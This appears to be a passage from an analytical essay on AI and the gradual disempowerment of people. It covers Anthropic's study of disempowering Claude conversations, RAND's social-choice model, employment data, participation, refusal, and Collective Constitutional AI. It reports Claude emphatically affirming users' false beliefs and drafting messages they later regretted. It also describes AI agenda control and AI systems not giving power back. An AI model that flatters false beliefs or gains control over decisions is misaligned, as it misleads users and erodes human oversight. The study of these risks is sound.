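Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The other two worked at Anthropic, which gave the study data that outsiders can't get but also meant that they were assessing their employer's product.

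They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might persuade her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

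Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation in which a woman asks Claude whether to leave her husband and follows its advice could count as showing this potential, even if she would have reached the same decision alone. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a second rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential.

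The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude typically agreed emphatically with a belief the user already held, such as that intelligence agencies were following him. It rarely invented false information. Moderate or severe potential for any of the problems studied appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development, the most common use. The researchers point out that small rates can still involve many people. At this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality.

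The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of them had ended a relationship or confronted a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then telling Claude "it wasn't me". These are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not go back and say so.

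The ratings are approximate. Sharma and colleagues report that the model came within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the human rating for every conversation that people rated none, mild or moderate. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

#### A rising trend with several possible causes

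The researchers looked for a trend by classifying more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. This was partly because people were bringing more personal problems to Claude, but the rate also rose within personal subjects, so the change of subject can't explain all of the increase.

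The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it happened over several months, and a new model would probably have caused a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. If newer models make fewer programming mistakes, for example, fewer programmers will leave angry ratings, and emotional conversations will make up more of the sample even if they are no more common than before. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right.

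Their finding about approval is more useful for the structural argument. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was also above average for conversations in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average for those in which they regretted their actions. A company that trained its chatbot to earn high ratings could therefore unintentionally encourage some of these harms. However, when the researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score possible answers during training, choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

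The study by Sharma and colleagues has no comparison group of people who took the same problems to a friend, another source of advice or nobody, so it can't show whether Claude left its users worse off. It also measures something different from what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within her situation if she sees it accurately and acts on her own values as far as she can. By this standard, a population could count as empowered while having no influence over its government.

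Sharma and colleagues suggest a link between the two. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI systems will probably compete with people who work alone. If the teams win but their work reflects human values less well, the economy could drift away from what people want even while people still hold most jobs. Nobody has tested this idea, and a study of single conversations could not test it.

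### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure influence over collective decisions using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. In a five-person council that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten of them.

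The report describes three ways AI can reduce human agency. Disenfranchisement means fewer people take part in decisions. AI enfranchisement means AI systems gain decision-making power. Agenda control means AI systems shape which options people get to consider. The table applies each to the invented council.

| Arrangement | People voting | AI systems voting | Size of minimal coalitions | Number of minimal coalitions | All-human coalitions |
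|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original council | 5 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Disenfranchisement: automation removes two members | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| AI enfranchisement: two AI systems join | 5 | 2 | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Agenda control: an AI system picks the shortlist | 5 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

With two AI systems on the council, no person has lost a seat, but only one in seven minimal coalitions consists entirely of people. Agenda control changes nothing in the table, even if the AI system removed the option every member would have preferred. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people would not know about the options they never saw.

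An analyst can make agenda control visible by counting the shortlist as part of the decision. To pass, a proposal then needs the AI system and any three councillors, so there are still ten minimal coalitions, but each has four members and none is all human. The answer changes completely depending on where the analyst draws the boundary, the same difficulty Selbst and colleagues found in audits of fairness.

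Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. This describes a society run by one AI system, but also one run by a human dictator or by a council of five people who act only when they all agree. An analyst therefore learns little from the number of coalitions without also looking at who belongs to them. The mathematics also doesn't show that the end state would be permanent. Boudreaux expects permanence for practical reasons: AI systems might not give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from thousands of institutions would be costly.

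*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes a simpler simulation. An AI system suggests the action it rates as best for a person, and each suggestion slightly changes how valuable the possible actions are. The person gradually loses options even though the system is designed to help. When the programmers make the system protect future options, the person keeps them. But the programmers also chose how suggestions affect the value of actions, so the simulation shows only that helpful advice could narrow people's choices.

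### Measures for the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of their three societal systems. Some already exist, at least in part:

| System | Proposed measures | What people can measure now |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP, AI's share of GDP, human control over economic decisions | Statistical agencies publish labour's share, but income from AI is mixed in with other business income |
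| Culture | How much popular content people make, how common and how deep relationships with AI are, how culture spreads | Sharma and colleagues describe emotional attachment among one company's users |
| State | Complexity of laws, AI's role in courts, policy and security, whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes | Researchers can analyse the text of laws, but evidence on AI's role is scattered |

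The evidence on culture and the state is thin. Sharma and colleagues found that strongly attached users most often treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist, and that many others treated it as a romantic partner. They also cite a 2025 report that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. Neither finding shows who is influencing whom. A member of parliament who uses AI may be expressing her own view more clearly or reading out one she would not otherwise have held.

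Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of these systems have no external reference point for judging their alignment. A doctor can call 40°C a fever because she knows what temperature is normal, but nobody knows what level of legal complexity would mean that citizens had lost control. Laws can also become longer for many reasons unrelated to AI.

The labour share has a longer record, but changes in it are also hard to attribute to AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as nearly constant for over a century, yet a widely used official measure for American businesses fell noticeably in the 2000s, long before companies had language models. Economists still disagree about how much trade, earlier automation and weaker competition contributed to the fall. A further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause. It would also leave open whether power had passed to machines or to shareholders,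 the question on which Davidson and Kulveit disagree.

### What young workers' jobs show

In August 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers.

The 19% gap compares employment in the two groups, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young people in these jobs were dismissed. With employment in both groups starting at 100, the gap would be 19% if the exposed group fell to 81 and the other stayed at 100. It would also be about 19% if the exposed group fell only to 89 and the other grew to 110.

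AI may have taken over the simple tasks that companies used to give beginners, but there are other possible explanations. American interest rates rose steeply from 2022, and technology companies, which employ many people in exposed jobs, cut back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Companies may also have stopped hiring beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not it can yet.

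These explanations lead to different predictions. If interest rates were responsible, the gap should narrow when borrowing becomes cheaper, and young people in other industries that depend on borrowing should have suffered too. If AI is replacing workers, the gap should be widest in companies that use it most and in tasks that it can complete alone. If managers are acting on expectations, the gap should also appear in companies that have hardly begun to use AI, and some of those companies should start hiring again if the software falls short of those expectations.

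Whatever its cause, the gap so far is better evidence of harm to a particular group than of lost human influence, because most of these workers' older colleagues still have their jobs. The gap would support Kulveit and colleagues' account more directly if it spread to experienced workers, who, according to that account, would also have no better jobs to move into.

### Can anyone refute a scenario?

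One objection to the gradual disempowerment scenario is that no observation could count against it. Both falling and rising wages would fit it, because in Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model wages rise before they collapse. Its defenders could also say that people who don't protest haven't noticed the danger, and that companies and governments will defeat those who do. Jedlička's complaint that the scenarios leave out effective resistance is partly this objection.

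Probability makes the objection more exact. After an observation, the odds that a theory is true change according to this rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the theory is true) / (chance of it if the theory is false)

Suppose someone gives the theory that AI will permanently disempower people a 20% chance of being true. If rising wages are equally likely whether or not the theory is true, seeing them should leave her estimate at 20%. A better test would be whether public agencies that have used AI for years can go back to human decisions when they try, because the result could move her estimate in either direction. To use invented numbers, suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that most attempts would fail if the theory is true, and a 20% chance if it is false. If most did fail, her estimate would rise to about 43%. If most succeeded, it would fall to about 11%.

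Structural-risk researchers reply that nobody can observe an irreversible loss in time to prevent it. The measures proposed so far show at best how much influence people have at a given moment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats this separately from the probability that people will keep or regain influence. People could delegate nearly every decision and still be able to take them all back within a month, or they could make most decisions today while losing the skills to keep making them.

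The reply is correct, but it would protect any imagined catastrophe from criticism, however absurd. Researchers don't have to wait for the final outcome, but they still have to test the steps that are supposed to lead to it. Engineers judge the safety of a new reactor without waiting for a meltdown, but they do test the pumps. Researchers could likewise test whether institutions treat people worse once they need fewer of them, and whether organisations that delegate decisions lose the ability to take them back.

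People's responses to a warning make it harder to test. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) stresses that handing decisions to AI is "not inevitable" and would result from collective human choices. A warning can therefore look mistaken because people heeded it. Researchers can partly get around this by comparing countries that acted on the warning with countries that ignored it. If those that ignored it did as well, the warning was probably wrong, at least for the period studied.

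Sociotechnical critics' standard of evidence can also delay the recognition of harm. An audit or a court case needs victims, and even identifiable victims can take years to attract attention. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the regulator found the risk model discriminatory seven years after it was introduced. For slower and more diffuse harms, the same kind of proof will probably come late.

### What five years could show

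By 2031, researchers could have followed a few dozen public agencies as they replaced staff with AI. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often humans override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision AI handles. The override rate is ambiguous on its own, because it can fall when AI makes fewer mistakes or when staff stop catching them. Suppose AI makes 10 mistakes in every 100 recommendations and staff override 8 of them. If a few years later it makes 4 mistakes and staff override 3, overrides have fallen by more than half, but staff still catch three-quarters of the mistakes. If they override none, the agency has lost its human check. Researchers could tell these cases apart by planting a few recommendations they know to be wrong.

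Critics who regard disempowerment as speculation should take it more seriously if, among agencies that use software to decide claims, those that cut the most staff became worse at correcting mistakes for everyone, including wealthy and well-connected claimants. Existing accounts of injustice predict that poor claimants will suffer first, but not that a lawyer with friends in parliament will be unable to get a wrong decision reversed. The software would have to be equally accurate in all the agencies, because otherwise bad predictions could explain the difference.

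Structural-risk researchers should become less worried if the harm stayed concentrated among people who already had little influence, while others could still get decisions changed after AI had taken over most of the work. They should also lower their estimate of permanent loss if agencies could run without AI for a month and make decisions as well as before. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, so some of this evidence might come from the agencies themselves.

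The job market also offers a test of the claim that AI will replace people in nearly all roles. The claim would look weaker if the employment gap for young workers closed while companies used AI much more, and stronger if the gap spread to workers in their forties and was largest in the companies that used AI most. But all of these tests depend on AI taking over much more work by 2031. If it did not, good results would show only that institutions can cope with the amount of AI they already have.

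## What remedies does each tradition propose, and are they compatible?

Sociotechnical critics mostly want to give people more say over the AI systems that affect them, including the power to reject a system. Structural-risk researchers want people to keep their influence over an economy and a state that may stop needing human work. The two sets of remedies are largely compatible, but some would weaken others, and a government could adopt either set in a way that defeated the purpose of the other.

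### Participation and its critics

Fairness researchers use "participation" to mean that people other than the technical designers, especially those a system affects, help shape it. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace the practice mainly to Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, where researchers wanted workers to have more control over their wages and tasks. In the same decades, large American companies took up a weaker version, asking office workers to help design office technology. This improved the products but did not necessarily benefit the workers.

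The word therefore covers very different arrangements. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, distinguish three:

- **Participation as work:** People produce or label the data a model learns from, often without knowing it or being paid. Someone who picks out photographs to prove to a website that she is human may be doing this.
- **Participation as consultation:** Designers ask people for their views in a workshop or a short project, and then carry on without them.
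- **Participation as justice:** Designers and a community work together for a long time, on terms that benefit both.

The number of participants is a poor measure of their power. More than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries helped sort the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a collection that researchers used to train and test image-recognition systems. The workers had no say in what anyone did with it. It is more useful to ask who takes part, at what stage, and whether they can change or stop the system.

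Suppose the benefits agency in the earlier example signs the contract for its model and, a month later, invites 30 claimants to a weekday morning workshop where they may comment on the wording of the refusal letters. Claimants who work in the mornings or read poorly stay away, and those who come are too late to affect the purchase. The same 30 people would have had real power if the agency had asked them before buying the model and promised to abide by a vote against it. The agency would still have to make it possible for the poorest claimants to attend, since Birhane and colleagues warn that invitations to participate typically miss the people who are worst off.

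Participation can also become extraction, in which a community does the work and somebody else takes the benefit, even when the participants have power. In one project that Birhane and colleagues describe, more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves to improve machine translation for African languages. They voted on their meeting agendas and produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 languages. But a company with more data and computing power could use the results to build its own product, and the speakers of those languages might gain little.

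Token consultation is the opposite failure, because the participants' work has no effect. Some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, and Sloane and colleagues warn that the experts may hold the workshop and ignore what people say. Birhane and colleagues compare such exercises to colonial rule in Africa, where the British used local chiefs to make their orders look legitimate. They quote Sherry Arnstein, who wrote in 1969 that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

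Sloane and colleagues think the AI industry's business model makes both failures likely. A company profits by selling the same product in many places at little extra cost, whereas a partnership with a community may cost as much in the hundredth town as in the first. They doubt that a company under these pressures can make a genuinely just product. This seems too strong as a general rule, because a law could require every vendor to pay for local participation, so that none would lose business by doing so. But their account is a good explanation of why voluntary participation tends to be brief.

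Birhane and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, also set a limit on what participation should do. Decisions about matters such as law enforcement belong to democratic institutions, because citizens have a right to hold those institutions to account, while participants in a company's workshop have no such right.

### Refusal

People can also refuse to take part. Cifor, Garcia and colleagues list ten refusals in the *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (2019) and pair each with a commitment. For example, they refuse to accept that data systems are too complex for affected people to understand, and commit to making those systems intelligible and controllable. They want "no" to be a real option whenever someone uses an online service, but acknowledge that not everyone can refuse safely. Refusal can also include working from within, and their last commitment is to enter compromised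 places, such as universities and technology companies, to change them.

A companion text, Manifest-No's *Why refusal*, draws on Indigenous feminist thinkers and includes coerced participation among the things a community may refuse. By this reasoning, a community does not benefit from being invited to help with the details of a system that a government has already decided to use.

Ganesh and Moss (2022), in *Resistance and refusal to algorithmic harms*, contrast refusal with the usual response to complaints about AI, in which large technology companies turn people's objections to a harmful system into design changes. People who refuse question whether the technology should have the role it has. *From access and transparency to refusal* describes refusal as a chance to renegotiate relations between citizens and powerful states and companies.

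Ganesh and Moss discuss Kronos, software that Starbucks used to schedule shifts. According to a summary by Wright (2022), in *Resistance and refusal to algorithmic harms*, the software gave a single mother a shift that began at 8 a.m. She had to get up at 5 a.m. for the three-hour journey to her childcare and then to work. An engineer could stop the software from giving early shifts to parents with long journeys. That would help her, so design changes are worth having. But she still couldn't afford a home near her childcare, and the company would still decide her hours. She could hardly refuse the schedule alone without risking her job.

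Refusal therefore usually has to be collective. In *Towards Algorithmic Luddism*, Charitsis, Laamanen and Lehtiniemi connect it to class politics for a similar reason. They study collective action against algorithmic control and compare it to the Luddite movement, because such control particularly affects disadvantaged people.

### What became of two refusals

A Māori community in New Zealand refused to hand over recordings of its language, te reo Māori. Over ten days in 2018, speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech, which was enough, according to Birhane and colleagues, to build tools such as a speech recogniser. Researchers are usually expected to share their data openly, which would have let companies use the recordings too, so the community had to take explicit steps to prevent this. Its members argued that commercial tools would let people with no connection to the language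 shape its future. They adopted rules requiring that Māori people build any technology based on the recordings and be the main ones to benefit.

By keeping control of its recordings, the community kept the chance to build better tools than outsiders could, but it could not stop outsiders from building tools for the language. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on audio from the internet, and it supports Māori.

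Scroll.in's *Digital luddites aren't anti progress they want to democratise technology* reports that more than 3,000 Google employees protested in 2018 against a contract to supply AI to the American military, and that Google adopted ethical guidelines as a result. Google also let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. In February 2025 Google removed from its guidelines a promise not to develop AI for weapons. The executives who announced the change cited global competition for leadership in AI. Scroll.in adds that the company expanded its defence business.

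The protest changed one company's conduct for about seven years, but it probably did much less to slow the military's use of AI, as the competitive account of AI risk would predict. Hollywood's writers were in a stronger position when they went on strike in 2023, because they bargained with all the major studios at once. The resulting agreement set the same limits on AI for every one of those studios, so none could gain an advantage over the others by ignoring the limits.

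Structural-risk researchers have another reason to care about refusal, since implicit alignment depends largely on people's ability to withhold their work. Google's staff had some power in 2018 because Google needed programmers. If AI could do their jobs, 3,000 signatures might achieve nothing, so collective refusal works best before AI can replace the workers.

### Keeping people influential

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They propose measuring the problem and pursuing three kinds of remedy.

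One proposed remedy is to limit how much influence AI gains. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI may do on its own in certain fields, and restrict its ability to own property or trade in markets. They could also tax the revenue AI generates and spend some of the money on keeping people employed in important sectors.

For example, suppose a clerk costs an employer £50,000 a year, and AI that does the same work costs £20,000. If the government pays £10,000 towards the clerk's wages and charges a £20,000 tax on the AI, both cost £40,000, so the employer has no financial reason to replace the clerk. But an employer who hides the AI from the tax office saves £20,000. If the price of the AI then falls to £5,000, the tax has to rise to £35,000 to have the same effect, and hiding the AI saves £35,000. A competitor in a country without the tax pays only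 £5,000 for the same work.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. A stopgap can still be valuable if people use the extra time to find a lasting solution.

The next group of remedies would strengthen people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues want democratic processes that are faster, more representative and harder to corrupt. They would also require AI systems or their outputs to be understandable, so that people can still navigate the law or follow a scientific argument unaided. Forecasting tools and new methods of collective bargaining could help people see where society is heading and agree on a different course. AI delegates could also argue for people's interests at the speed of the systems they faced.

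They doubt that more influence is always better, because a direct democracy, in which citizens vote on policies themselves, might be easier to manipulate. If AI-made propaganda persuaded most voters to give up their privacy, a parliament might delay the decision, but a referendum the following week would not. The same propaganda could also sway members of parliament, so this concern supports slower decisions and better sources of information more than it supports leaving decisions to representatives.

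Finally, Kulveit and colleagues call for research on system-wide alignment, the "ecosystem alignment" for which they have a name but no method.

### Where the remedies conflict

A government could preserve people's total influence but leave it as unjustly distributed as before. If a law required a human official to approve every decision to reclaim a benefit, the state would still need its officials, as Kulveit and colleagues want. But human officials and judges enforced the rule that ruined Dutch parents, so parents in the same position would gain nothing unless the law also changed the rule or gave them a better way to appeal. A tax on AI that paid an income only to citizens would support most people but leave out foreign residents, who were already worse protected.

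The traditions can also conflict in the opposite direction. If caseworkers in one region reject immigrants' claims out of prejudice, and software would judge every claim accurately, an immigrant has good reason to prefer the software. But a structural-risk researcher would worry that replacing the caseworkers removes one more group of people who could refuse an unjust order. Both concerns are valid, and the agency could satisfy both by letting the software approve claims but requiring a human official whose record outsiders can check to approve each refusal.

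AI delegates could undermine the participation they are meant to protect. Suppose a council plans to demolish an estate with 400 tenants, and each tenant's delegate submits an objection. The council's own AI system summarises the objections in one page. Every tenant is represented, but none has met a neighbour, learned how the council works or found out that a hundred others would join a rent strike. Birhane and colleagues count skills, social ties and a capacity for self-determination among the benefits of participation, and people gain these by taking part themselves. They also distinguish inclusion from participation, since someone can belong to a group without speaking or voting in it.

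But many tenants would never have gone to a meeting, because they work at night or struggle with official letters. A delegate that explained the plan and told them when to attend would increase participation. The conflict arises mainly when delegates act in people's place, which is also why people might want them if decisions come too fast to follow. Kulveit and Davidson's argument over whether delegates would protect people doesn't resolve this problem, because even a perfectly loyal delegate could leave its owner with less practice in politics.

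The two traditions also want participation to happen at different speeds. Kulveit and colleagues ask for faster democratic processes, while Sloane and colleagues ask for long relationships built on trust. If a community needs 18 months to reach an agreement with a vendor that replaces its model every three months, the vendor will have replaced the model six times by then. The community could avoid this problem by negotiating over the system's purpose and the right to withdraw from it, which need not change with every new version.

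### A constitution from the public

Anthropic's experiment with public input drew on both traditions, using a technique from AI safety to answer fairness researchers' question of whose values a model should follow. In that technique, Constitutional AI, a company writes a list of principles, and the model learns to prefer answers that fit them better. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked members of the public to supply the principles. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and the others at the Collective Intelligence Project, and they published at FAccT.

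The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. The survey company could not select for race, and the researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals using Polis, an online tool for collecting opinions. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based directly on Anthropic's existing constitution.

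Researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and irrelevant ones, which left 275. They divided the voters into two groups with similar opinions and gave each statement a consensus score:

score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to enter the constitution. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and everyone in A and 60% of B support a statement. About 87% of all voters support it, but it scores 0.60 and fails. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74 and passes, although slightly fewer voters support it overall.

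*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The score protects a large minority better than a simple vote would, but it does little for a small one. If 30 disabled people in an opinion group of 500 all rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, agreement in the group would still be 94%. Disabled people did well in the actual process because other participants supported a principle in favour of accessibility.

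#### What changed

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the ideas in the public's version also appeared in Anthropic's. The public emphasized objectivity and accessibility more, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, and did about as well as the other in tests of language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

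This is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely such models follow particular principles in their constitutions.

#### What stayed with the company

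The participants wrote and voted on statements, while the researchers chose whom to invite, which statements to remove and how to word the final principles. The researchers included 95 ideas in the public's constitution to match the number in Anthropic's own. They left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve, although values often matter most in those cases.

Anthropic also kept control of every decision that could not be expressed as a list of principles. The researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because training the model on it would not enable the model to report anything. By the same test, they would have had to remove a demand that Anthropic not sell its model to employers planning mass redundancies. Huang and colleagues say that their process does not cover organisational and governance decisions, and worry that it could distract people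 from those decisions.

In Sloane and colleagues' terms, this was consultation. It was unusually open, since the researchers published the participants' anonymised contributions and the code used to create the constitution. But participants could not stop anything or require Anthropic to use the result. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the experiment about understanding and accessibility for people with disabilities. Participants had influenced a commercial product, but the company decided which of their ideas to adopt.

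The experiment would also do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because a chatbot could follow the public's principles perfectly and still replace most of the people who wrote them.

### Measures with support from both sides

Some measures would correct injustices now and also preserve people's influence later:

| Measure | Why sociotechnical critics would support it | Why structural-risk researchers would support it |
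|---|---|---|
| Appeals to an official with the time and authority to reverse a decision | People who were wrongly refused can get redress | The state still depends on officials who can say no |
| Collective bargaining before an employer automates | Workers can change or block a harmful system | Workers use their bargaining power while they have it |
| Decisions that people can understand without AI | Those affected can challenge them | Citizens can still direct the institutions that govern them |
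| Regular tests of whether an agency can return to human decisions | A community can withdraw its consent after a trial | A loss of influence stays reversible |

The measure on understandable decisions has support in both literatures. Kulveit and colleagues propose it, and Cifor and colleagues take a very similar position when they refuse to accept that systems are too complex for the people they affect to understand. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers share concerns about transparency and inadequate governance. The two traditions might still disagree about how to spend limited money on the measure. An agency that could afford only one new appeals office, for example, would have to choose between the district with the most wrongful refusals and the one where automation was advancing fastest.

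Sociotechnical critics have reason to oppose a subsidy that keeps people employed whatever they do. If the Dutch government had used a tax on AI to employ more human fraud investigators, it would have preserved human participation in the state but might have ruined more families. These critics would also have reason to oppose replacing public hearings with AI delegates, even if the delegates won better terms for the people they represented.

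Structural-risk researchers have reason to oppose participation that exists mainly to make people accept automation. Sloane and colleagues note that designers have used participatory methods when they expected the public to resist a product. Caseworkers who help improve the software that will replace them may make it fairer to claimants, but their agency may then dismiss them sooner. Many sociotechnical critics would object to this too, though some claimants might reasonably accept it if the software made fewer mistakes. The caseworkers could protect themselves and the claimants by helping only if the agency keeps enough staff to hear appeals.
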